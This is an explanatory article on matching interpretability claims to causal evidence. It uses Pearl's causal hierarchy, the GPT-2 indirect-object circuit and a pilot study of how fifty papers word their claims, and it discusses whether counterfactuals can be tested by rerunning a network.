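# Matching interpretability claims to causal evidence, and testing whether they hold on new inputs

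## Interpretability experiments and the three levels of causal question

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal values carry and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. Most recent work is on language models, and a branch called mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the steps of the computation itself. Findings are usually stated in short sentences with a causal verb, such as a layer "encodes" sentiment or a group of components "is the mechanism" for a task. How much evidence such a claim needs depends on the verb, and researchers can easily choose a stronger verb than their experiment supports.

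Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, construct a simple case. A researcher runs a language model on passages labelled positive or negative, records the internal values at layer 12, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from those values alone. The classifier is right on 92% of passages kept out of the training set, so layer 12 contains sentiment information that a linear classifier can extract. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information, because the researcher only recorded the values and didn't change them. Layer 12 might carry sentiment only as a by-product of something else, and every later layer might ignore it. To find out, the researcher would have to change the sentiment information at layer 12 and observe the effect on the output.

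### The parts of a network and the methods for studying them

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each token's position it keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts out representing the token and its place in the text. Each of the model's layers in turn reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Any internal value the model computes along the way is called an activation.

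Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at this and earlier positions to determine how much attention each position gets. It then writes a transformed copy of the information at those positions, weighted by attention, into the current position's stream. Each layer has several heads in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP, that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

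Two common methods begin by observing the network as it runs. A probe is a small classifier, like the one in the sentiment example, trained to predict some property from recorded activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a set of "features", with a penalty that keeps most features off at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept, and they name the features by looking at the text that turns them on.

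The other methods change the model's activations. Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The first prompt is usually an altered version of the second, called a paired prompt. Many papers call it a "counterfactual input", but "counterfactual" has a different and stricter meaning in the theory below. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that a researcher adds to the activations at a chosen strength, for instance to push the model towards refusing requests.

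A circuit is a hypothesis that a particular subset of a network's components and connections accounts for a behaviour. Researchers look for circuits and test them mostly by ablation and patching.

### The indirect-object circuit

Critics and defenders of these methods keep returning to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Interpretability in the Wild* for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification. (Joshi and colleagues shorten the prompt to "Mary gave a book to...", with the names in other roles.) To generate their prompts, Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and used both orders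 of the two names in the opening clause.

Their main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name is the model's first choice among all tokens, not just more probable than the other name.

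A person could solve the task by finding the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does something close to this, using 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Proposed job, in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
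| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to find the first, and send much the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
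| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

Twenty-six heads is 18% of the model's 144. The paper's own figure is 1.1%, because it counts each head separately at every token position.

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's influence only along chosen paths. They paired each prompt with one that used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no right answer. Patching from these prompts into heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference, so the researchers called these heads name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, so they called these negative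 name movers. They then looked for the heads that the name movers' queries depend on, and found the four S-inhibition heads.

What do those four pass on? Wang and colleagues patched them from prompts that reversed one kind of information at a time, and separated two signals: which name is the repeat, and where its first occurrence stands. The logit difference came out close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

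where each $S$ is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model now preferred "John" almost as firmly as it had preferred "Mary". The backup heads were a surprise. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started doing the same work.

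To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over the three-name prompts, which keep the grammar of the sentence but lose the information about who is repeated. Write $F(M)$ for the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ for the average with only the circuit's heads left working. The gap between them was 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's 3.56 that it kept, was 87%. The MLPs stayed on throughout this test. When the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference dropped to −1.1. The 87% therefore describes the 26 heads working together with all the model's MLPs, whose role the researchers left for later work.

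### Structural causal models and the three rungs

The theory used to sort these experiments comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and its basic object is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines this model as having four parts: background variables $U$, whose values come from outside the model; the variables $V$ that the model explains; one function for each variable in $V$, giving its value from its direct causes and the background; and a probability distribution over the background. Each function is an assignment, $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the direct causes and the arrow shows that the assignment runs only from causes to effect.

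Their example is a game with two dice, $U_1$ and $U_2$. The players see only the sum $X \leftarrow U_1 + U_2$ and the difference $Y \leftarrow U_1 - U_2$, not the dice. This small model is enough to distinguish Pearl's three kinds of question.

The first level is association, written $P(y \mid x)$, which is the probability of $y$ given that we see $x$. Suppose players roll two dice, and let $X$ be the sum and $Y$ the difference. Before the players see the sum, the probability that the difference is zero is 1/6. If they see that the sum is 2, both dice must show one, so the probability rises to 1.

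Intervention is the second rung. The do-operator, $do(X = x)$, replaces the function that normally produces $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If someone rigs the scoreboard so that the sum always reads 2, the dice roll as before and the difference still comes from the dice, so $P(Y = 0 \mid do(X = 2))$ is 1/6. The sum predicts the difference very well but has no effect on it. Similarly, a probe's 92% accuracy might come from a feature that has no effect on the network's output.

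Counterfactuals are on the third rung. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ as the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that $X$ was actually $x'$ and $Y$ was actually $y'$. Suppose the sum came up 2 and the difference 0, and we want to know what the difference would have been on that roll if the scoreboard had read 12. Pearl's method has three steps. We first infer the background from what happened (abduction), which tells us that both dice showed one. We then set $X$ to 12 (action). Finally, we run the model forward with the same background (prediction). The difference is 1 − 1, so it would certainly have been 0. The corresponding intervention, $P(Y = 0 \mid do(X = 12))$, gives 1/6 again because it averages over all possible rolls, whereas the counterfactual concerns only this one.

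A different machine, which draws the sum at random and then picks a difference to go with it, could produce exactly the same record of a million games. In that machine, forcing the sum to 2 would force the difference to 0. Someone who had only the record and no idea how the scores arise could not tell the two machines apart, even by watching more games. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one rung almost always leave questions on the higher rungs undetermined, unless the investigator brings in some knowledge of the mechanism.

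A neural network fits the definition comfortably. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the activations as the variables and the network's own operations as the functions, and an intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant. They also point out an advantage over the study of weather, brains or economies, which is that researchers can measure and set a network's internal values exactly. Their model is deterministic. Chance comes in through the choice of prompt, which plays the part of the dice, and through random sampling of the output if the model uses it. With $h$ for an activation and $y$ for the output, the three rungs look like this for one of the name movers:

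| Rung | Formula | A question about head 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Association | $p(y \mid h)$ | On prompts where the head attends strongly to "Mary", is "Mary" a likelier answer? |
| Intervention | $p(y \mid do(h = h'))$ | If we overwrite the head's output with its value from a paired prompt, how much does the logit difference change on average? |
| Counterfactual | $y_{h \leftarrow h'}$ | On this prompt, where the model answered "Mary", would it have answered "John" had the head's output been different? |

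Wang and colleagues have evidence on the first two rungs, association and intervention. The evidence of association is that the more a name mover attends to a name, the more strongly it writes in that name's favour, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. The patching results are interventional evidence. More generally, Joshi and colleagues place probing and the features that a sparse autoencoder learns on the first rung, and ablation, patching and steering on the second. They use the term "rung mismatch" for a claim that needs a higher rung than its experiment reaches.

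### The quantity behind a claim

Before judging whether the evidence for a claim is good enough, it helps to write down the estimand, which is the statisticians' term for the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it. For the sentiment probe, the estimand is how well a linear classifier can recover the label from layer 12. For the claim that the model uses sentiment, it is how much the output changes when someone alters the sentiment information at layer 12. Even a very precise measurement of the first quantity does not measure the second. The estimand determines the claim's rung, and *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) proposes classifying causal questions in general the same way.

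The estimand behind the circuit's faithfulness score is

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p_{\text{IOI}}}\big[f(C(X); X)\big]$$

where $f$ is the logit difference, $C(X)$ is the output on prompt $X$ with every head outside the circuit ablated, and $p_{\text{IOI}}$ is the distribution of prompts that the 15 templates generate. Two separate choices went into this. $C(X)$ fixes what the researchers do to the network, and so the kind of causal claim they can make. The subscript fixes which inputs the claim is about.

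Either choice can change without the other. Someone could record attention patterns on the same templates, which would move from intervention to association but keep the same subscript. The subscript could also change alone. Wang and colleagues tested the model on prompts that mention the indirect object a second time, adding a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over. The full model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "John" and also to the second "Mary", which is absent from the original templates. The 87% was an average over the original templates, so it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour the circuit would keep on prompts like these.

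Testing a claim on more inputs does not make up for weak causal evidence, or the reverse. If a sentiment probe kept its 92% accuracy on news, fiction and chat logs, the result would cover many more inputs but would still show only that sentiment can be read from the model's activations. An exact account of what head 9.9 contributed on a single prompt would answer a counterfactual question, the hardest of the three kinds, but would not show what the head contributes on other prompts.

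## Comparing the level of a claim with the level of its evidence

Anyone who can write down the estimand of an experiment can also write down the estimand of the sentence that reports it, and the two often differ. Joshi and colleagues make this comparison their test of a causal claim. They call the quantity that the wording implies the "asked-for" estimand, and the quantity that the experiment recovers the "identified" one. The test has three steps:

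1. Write down the quantity that someone would need to know before asserting the sentence.
2. Write down the quantity that the experiment measured.
3. Find the rung of each. If the sentence is on a higher rung than the experiment, the claim has a rung mismatch.

The level of the evidence is usually easy to identify, because it depends mostly on whether the researcher only recorded activations or changed them. For counterfactual evidence, Joshi and colleagues also require a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. The level of the claim is harder to identify. Few papers state an estimand, so the reader has to infer the level from the verb in the claim.

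A researcher whose claim is stronger than the evidence can run a stronger experiment or make a weaker claim, and the weaker claim is often all that anyone needs. Joshi and colleagues cite as a good example a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models in production. Kramár and colleagues report where the probes fail to generalise and whether the deployment worked. They don't claim to know what the models represent, so evidence of association is enough.

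A claim can pass the test and still be false. Evidence of the right kind can fit several explanations, which Joshi and colleagues call an identification gap, and it may come from a narrow set of prompts.

### A probe, a patched head and a steering vector

Suppose the researcher with the 92% sentiment probe reports that the model "represents sentiment at layer 12". The experiment recovered something more modest, which is that at least one classifier $g$ in some family $\mathcal{G}$ predicts the label well:

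$$\exists\, g \in \mathcal{G}:\ \Pr[g(h) = c] \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $c$ is the label, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, 8% in this case. If "represents" means that the model uses the information, the estimand is different:

$$p\big(y \mid do(h_{\parallel c} = \tilde{h})\big) \neq p(y)$$

where $h_{\parallel c}$ is the part of the activation that lies along the sentiment direction and $\tilde{h}$ is a value that the researcher puts in its place. This formula contains a do-operator and the probe's formula doesn't, so the claim is at least one rung too high. The probe supports only the weaker sentence "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12".

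Joshi and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang, who showed that probes can learn labels assigned at random, so part of a high score may come from the probe and not from the model. They also cite Elazar and colleagues, who found that how easily a probe reads a property from a model is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. Many different classifiers can also reach 92% accuracy by relying on different directions in the activations, so a researcher can't tell from the accuracy which direction to intervene on.

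For patching, Joshi and colleagues use head 9.6, one of the name movers in the indirect-object circuit. In their example, the replacement output comes from a prompt with the names swapped. The experiment recovers an average effect:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[p(y \mid do(h_S = \tilde{h}_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[p(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of patched components (here a single head) and $p$ is the distribution of prompts. If the output moves from one name towards the other, the researcher can say that changing head 9.6 changes the model's answers on these prompts. The evidence is causal, and on this point it is much better than the probe's.

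It doesn't show that head 9.6 "is the mechanism" for the task. That phrase suggests that the model needs the head and that nothing else would do the job. Joshi and colleagues treat need as counterfactual, because the question is whether the answer to a particular prompt $x_0$ would have been different without the head:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

It is debatable whether this takes more than an intervention in a network, since researchers can measure and set the network's values exactly, as Geiger and colleagues stress. Here, an ordinary intervention was enough to refute the strong claim. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, the backup heads compensated almost fully, which shows that the model can do the task without head 9.6.

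Joshi and colleagues also warn that the patching result may not hold on every prompt of this kind. That limit comes from the choice of $p$, not from the rung.

A steering vector is a harder case. Suppose a researcher finds a direction $v$ at layer 12 such that adding it to the activations makes the model's continuations more positive, and adding more of it makes them more positive still. The experiment shows that

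$$p\big(y \mid do(h = h + \alpha v)\big)\ \text{varies with}\ \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. (Patching fixes an activation at a chosen value, whereas steering shifts whatever value the prompt produced. Joshi and colleagues count both as interventions, because the researcher controls the change.) The result supports "adding $v$ makes the output more positive". Researchers often go on to say that the model has a sentiment variable and that $v$ is it, which implies that the model itself relies on $v$ when it processes sentiment in ordinary text.

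The stronger claim could be false even if the steering works perfectly. The vector might carry topic or formality along with sentiment, a quite different vector might work equally well, or the added vector might change the output through a route that the model never uses on its own. Joshi and colleagues therefore call $v$ a "control handle". To get closer to the stronger claim, they suggest checking that the vector works on other kinds of text, that it affects only the concept in question, and that interventions on it combine with the model's other computations as a causal model of the task predicts. These checks are all further interventions, so the steering researcher mostly needs better evidence from the same rung, and describing the problem as a missing rung is misleading.

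### How fifty papers word their claims

To see how often published wording goes beyond the method, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, drawn from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences, their workshops and preprints. They chose the papers to cover the main kinds of interpretability work, without formal sampling. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, read each paper in full and copied out its empirical claims, 186 in all. It then gave each claim one rung for the method behind it and another for its wording, following a written codebook:

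| Rung | Methods | Words that mark a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Linear probing, recording activations, sparse autoencoder features, attention maps | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering, edits to the weights, interchange interventions | "causally affects", "mediates", "influences", "is sufficient for" |
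| Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "performs", "stores", "controls", "the circuit" |

(An interchange intervention swaps an internal value between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing replaces activations wherever a hypothesis implies that the replacement should make no difference.)

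The gap score is the claim's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if the claim's rung is lower. A probing result reported with "encodes" scores two. A patching result reported as "the circuit" and a steering result reported with "controls" each score one.

One claim came from a conceptual analysis and had no method to score, which left 185. Of these, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher rung than their method, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims and two rungs for 12.4%. A two-rung gap means that a claim uses a rung-three verb but has only observational evidence. Of the 36 claims that relied on observational methods, 23 (64%) had a two-rung gap.

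Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 0.64 across 16 papers. The rate was 0.50 for the three papers on where models store factual knowledge, 0.45 for evaluations and benchmarks, and 0.35 for applied work. Joshi and colleagues attribute most of the one-rung gaps to the use of patching results to describe what each component does, with verbs like "performs", "moves" and "inhibits". By that standard, even the names of the heads in the indirect-object circuit overstate what patching can show, since a "name mover" is a head that moves names. However, the subtitle of Wang and colleagues' paper refers to "a circuit", which leaves open the possibility of others.

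The rate was hardly worse for the 135 claims from abstracts (53.3%), where authors have little room for caveats, than for the 51 from elsewhere in the papers (52.9%). Joshi and colleagues conclude that the strong verbs are a habit of the whole field rather than a result of compression.

Authors sometimes word their claims more carefully. One widely cited paper in the sample says facts are "stored" in parts of a network, based on causal tracing and weight edits. Elsewhere it says these parts mediate the model's factual predictions, which is what those experiments show. Joshi and colleagues also praise Chaudhary and Geiger's evaluation of sparse autoencoders, which mostly uses verbs that describe how well the method performed.

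### How much weight the count can bear

People wrote the rung definitions for this study and reviewed the reasoning on five calibration papers, but a language model did the main scoring. A check of 43 claims from 12 papers against the originals found no errors in 84% of the claims. Most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared. In two cases the annotator overlooked an ablation and scored the method as purely observational, which can only make the gap between claim and evidence look larger.

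Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models, including a new run of Claude Opus 4.5, score the same 186 claims with the same codebook. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Before seeing the data, they had set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56, below the threshold, for the claim's rung. All seven models agreed on the method's rung for 69.9% of the claims and on the claim's rung for 34.4%.

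| Model | Average method rung | Average claim rung | Claims worded above their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.75 | 2.17 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.69 | 2.22 | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.67 | 2.22 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.62 | 2.12 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 1.73 | 2.40 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.78 | 2.54 | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 1.77 | 2.56 | 65.6% |

The models rate what a patching experiment establishes fairly consistently, but their ratings of what "performs" asserts vary much more. Their average method rungs lie within 0.16 of each other, while their average claim rungs are spread over 0.44.

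Claude Opus 4.5 produced the headline figure of 53.5%, but the table lists it at 41.9%, from a rerun. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to procedure. The original scoring took place in an interactive session with search tools, repeated refinement and human oversight, whereas the rerun used one fixed prompt per claim. The 95% interval takes the scores as given and covers only the uncertainty from sampling these 50 papers, so it doesn't account for differences in how the claims were scored. The rerun's rate falls below the interval, and Mistral Large's lies above it.

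The seven rates average 51%, so "about half" is a fair description of how these models read these claims. It is less clear whether a human expert would read them the same way. Joshi and colleagues point out that the models all learned from much the same literature, so they could share its misreadings. People adjudicated about 25 calibration claims, but the published agreement tables compare the models only with one another. The models also received claims that had already been extracted, so the exercise didn't test whether another annotator would have picked the same sentences.

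Joshi and colleagues' sensitivity check lowers the rate to 47.0% by counting as having no gap the 12 claims whose gap depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb. This correction is mild. Almost every marker on the codebook's third rung is a verb or a definite article, yet only 12 of the 99 claims qualified, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Hedging made no difference to the scores. The annotator scored "may encode" as "encodes" and recorded the hedge only as lower confidence in the score. Authors who write "the circuit" in the abstract but concede in the discussion that other circuits may exist get the same score as authors who insist that theirs is the only one. Joshi and colleagues chose this approach to measure what a hurried reader, or a policymaker quoting the abstract, might take away. Ignoring words like "may" probably changed the scores little, since the annotator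 noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. Caveats elsewhere in the papers could matter more, but the study didn't record them.

For these reasons, the rate describes how papers word their claims, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. For example, one of their calibration papers describes an algorithm that a network learned as "fully" reverse-engineered. That wording is one or two rungs above the paper's evidence, which comes from ablations and weight analysis, but several other groups have since replicated the findings.

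### One verb on three rungs

The scores depend on which rung the codebook assigns to each verb, and Joshi and colleagues don't place verbs consistently. The codebook puts "encodes" on rung three. But when they analyse a probing paper that claims "the model encodes" a concept, they say that an intervention would settle the matter, which puts the claim on rung two. Their checklist for practitioners gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only association, which is rung one. A researcher who trains a probe and writes "the model encodes sentiment" therefore has a gap of two rungs, one rung or none between claim and evidence, depending on which part of the paper the reader uses.

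The codebook and the checklist also classify interchange interventions differently. The codebook puts them on the second rung, and Joshi and colleagues give a good reason for this: the procedure tests whether a pattern holds across pairs of inputs, but doesn't infer the background conditions of a single run, which Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals requires. The checklist counts interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence. As with "encodes", the checklist is more lenient, so an author could follow it faithfully and still add to the 53.5%.

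The phrase "the circuit" raises a similar difficulty. The codebook places it on the third rung, so a patching study that uses it is one rung short. In a separate discussion of uniqueness, however, Joshi and colleagues explain that a researcher who wrongly claims to have found the only circuit has failed to rule out others. They don't consider this a rung mismatch, because moving up a rung doesn't rule out other circuits. Since they attribute most one-rung gaps to a style of writing that includes this phrase, some of the 41.1% must be identification gaps counted as rung mismatches. The paper has no breakdown by verb or phrase that would show how many.

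The codebook's third rung is rather different from Pearl's, which concerns single cases. The claim "These heads perform the task" isn't about any particular run. It may well overstate how complete the explanation is, or how many prompts it covers, but the codebook's own label for such claims is "mechanistic". Joshi and colleagues also confuse counterfactuals with coverage in one version of the paper's abstract, listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, where they gloss counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". A counterfactual concerns a prompt that the model has already answered, so predicting behaviour on new prompts is a question of generalisation instead.

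People also have trouble with this kind of classification. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) had two people classify 30 interpretability papers by whether the abstract made an explicit causal claim, an implicit one, or only a claim of association. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.56 (Cohen's kappa). This matches the language models' 0.56 only by coincidence, since the categories and coefficients differ, but it gives no reason to think that people find the task much easier. Agreement was only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed the assumptions behind its causal claims, partly because the coders disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations was enough.

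In a separate audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu treated "causal interventions" as the name of a technique and not as a claim about causes. Under a looser rule, three of the ten would have moved from implicit to explicit causal claims. They report that no paper in either audit had a section on identification assumptions, but this is weaker evidence about the 30 papers in the other audit, because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, where no such section could appear. Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim. This would address the source of the problem, since readers would no longer have to guess from the verb.

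An author's verb is therefore a reason to ask what they mean, but not a reliable measure of it. Two researchers can both write "encodes" based on a probe, one meaning that a classifier can read the property and the other that the model computes with it. Only the second claims more than the probe shows. Stating the estimand beside the verb removes the ambiguity. For example, "Layer 12 encodes sentiment, in that a linear classifier recovers the label with 92% accuracy" has no rung mismatch, although an annotator who applied the codebook strictly would give it the maximum score of two.

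### Choosing the claim before the experiment

Other researchers had matched kinds of claim to kinds of evaluation before the pilot study. In their NeurIPS workshop paper *What's Your Use Case?*, Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023) note that people who use interpretations may be unable or unwilling to formulate a detailed causal model of a network, let alone evaluate one. They therefore break the goal of a mechanistic interpretation into smaller claims based on Pearl's hierarchy, each with its own method of evaluation. They also want to turn the evaluation criteria into training objectives, so that researchers could optimise an interpretability method for the claim they want to make.

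Joshi and colleagues start from a written claim and work back to its evidence, which suits a reader or a reviewer. Someone planning a study would do better to start with the claim that the intended use requires, as Reber and colleagues suggest. A probe is enough for flagging negative reviews, but a researcher who wants to change how the model responds to them needs an intervention from the outset.

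Both approaches assume that the researcher can say what the claim is about. The LessWrong essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that this is the hardest part and that causal inference can't help with it. Its example is the claim that an attention head causes a model to be truthful. Researchers can't write down an estimand for this claim until they have defined truthfulness and decided what it would mean to change it. Sentiment has the same problem, because a film's star rating and a reader's impression of the writer's mood are different variables, and probes trained on them might find different directions. The essay recommends defining each variable in plain language, using a language model to judge whether a text fits the definition, and having people check the judgements sample by sample. It also recommends that researchers publish the labelling procedure along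 with the code.

This objection doesn't affect the comparison of rungs, because a probe gives evidence of association however the researcher defines sentiment. It is a stronger objection to the pilot study, whose central variable is the rung of a claim. Joshi and colleagues defined that variable in a codebook and used language models for most of the scoring. A larger study would need to use the same definition in its codebook and checklist, and to include enough human scoring to show whether interpretability researchers assign "encodes" to the same rung as the models do.

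## Whether counterfactual claims can be tested in a network that can be rerun

Joshi and colleagues' abstract describes counterfactual claims about language models as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their codebook places patching experiments no higher than the second rung, intervention. This pessimism is justified for experiments on people, but a researcher can rerun a neural network on exactly the same input.

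### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose a fair coin decides whether each patient in a trial gets a drug. Write $X = 1$ for patients who get it and $Y = 1$ for patients who recover. A second fair coin, $U$, stands for everything else about a patient that affects recovery. In model A the drug does nothing, so $Y = U$. In model B, $Y = X \text{ xor } U$, which means that $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1. (Bareinboim and colleagues use an almost identical pair of models.)

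| Hidden coin $U$ | Model A, untreated | Model A, treated | Model B, untreated | Model B, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies | dies | dies | recovers |
| 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers | dies |

Every column has one death and one recovery, so half of the patients recover in both models whether researchers give the drug to everybody or to nobody. Watching the patients without intervening doesn't distinguish the models either, because each combination of $X$ and $Y$ occurs a quarter of the time in both.

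The two models disagree about whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. In model A, she must have had $U = 0$ and would have died anyway. In model B, she must have had $U = 1$ and would have recovered, so the drug killed her. A larger trial would not show which model is right.

Pearl's three steps (abduction, action and prediction) are easy to carry out within either model. But an investigator who doesn't know the function for $Y$ can't do the first step, which is to infer $U$, because the same death implies $U = 0$ in model A and $U = 1$ in model B. A trial can't make up for this, because each patient in it is either treated or untreated, and the counterfactual needs both outcomes for the same patient. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, a patient who has died can't be revived and given the other treatment.

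Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that this example is typical. For almost any causal model, there is another that agrees with it about the result of every experiment but disagrees about some counterfactual, so more data or computing power can't tell the two apart. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

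The theorem concerns an investigator who has the data a system produces but not the functions that produce it, as is usual in medicine and economics. Bareinboim and colleagues note that scientists in some fields, such as molecular biology or Newtonian physics, may know the mechanisms well enough to simulate them. Someone who can do that can compute any counterfactual directly.

Bareinboim and colleagues also describe an exception in which experiments alone can settle a counterfactual claim. Let $X$ copy a fair coin and let $Y$ copy $X$. Forcing $X$ to 0 or 1 always sets $Y$ to that value. If a hidden coin also affected $Y$, these results would vary. The same reasoning works for any experiment whose result never varies. If everyone who is given a drug recovers, then a particular patient who went without it would have recovered if they had taken it.

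### Running the same prompt twice

Joshi and colleagues' codebook places interchange interventions on the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder because the researcher intervenes (Pearl's "action") without inferring the background conditions of a single run ("abduction").

In a network, however, the researcher may have nothing to infer. In the deterministic models that Geiger and colleagues use for networks, the researcher sets the prompt by intervening on the input variables. If no variable feeds back into itself, the functions then have exactly one solution, and they still have exactly one after the researcher overwrites an activation. The prompt takes the place of the hidden coin $U$, and the researcher knows the prompt because they chose it.

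If the weights and the prompt are fixed, rerunning the network with one activation replaced gives the counterfactual output for that run. This applies to Joshi and colleagues' own formula for need, which is the condition that $y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0)$ differs from $y(x_0)$.

Let $g$ be the rest of the network, so the ordinary output is $y(x_0) = g(h_S(x_0), x_0)$ and the counterfactual output is $g(0, x_0)$. Abduction means looking up which prompt was used, action means setting $h_S$ to zero, and prediction means running an ordinary forward pass. If the two outputs differ, the claim is true of that prompt. For head 9.6 and the sentence about Mary and John, the test takes two runs of GPT-2 small.

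The researcher can test a counterfactual claim without inspecting the weights. On a fixed prompt, the same patch gives the same logits every time, apart from small rounding differences that can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Experiments are therefore enough, as with the copied coin. But the researcher must be able to overwrite activations, which most outsiders who study commercial models can't do.

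Joshi and colleagues leave the matter more open than their abstract suggests. They leave for future research the question of when patching coincides with a counterfactual in a transformer (the type of network described at the start), and mention coupling through the residual stream as a case where it might not. Zeroing one head changes what later heads read from the stream, which changes their output too, sometimes enough to compensate, as the backup name movers did. This makes the result harder to interpret, but it is still the right counterfactual, because everything downstream is supposed to respond to the change. Holding the later heads at their original values is a different counterfactual, which researchers can compute with another run.

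They also ask whether anyone can construct tasks on which the second and third rungs provably give different answers. To adapt the drug example, suppose a model answers "Mary" on 500 of 1,000 prompts and "John" on the rest, and the totals stay the same after a researcher overwrites some activation. The average effect is zero, but the patch may have changed none of the answers, as in model A, or reversed some or all of them, as in model B. Researchers running a drug trial could not tell these cases apart, but here they can compare both outcomes for every prompt. Any patching experiment that runs the same prompts with and without the patch produces this counterfactual evidence, and researchers lose it when they keep only the average.

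Joshi and colleagues illustrate a third-rung question with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. They ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse on that occasion. Finding such a change might take a long search, and several quite different changes might work. But the researcher can check each candidate by making the change and rerunning the prompt.

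Each rerun tests only one specific counterfactual. Setting a head's output to zero, for example, can have a different effect from setting it to its average over other prompts.

### When the model samples its words

The argument so far is about logits, which involve no chance. A chatbot's reply usually involves some, because the program that runs the model picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a researcher changes an activation and the new reply differs from the old one, the difference may come from the change or from the random picks.

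Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, deal with this by separating the chance from the computation. They write the choice of each token as

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\big]$$

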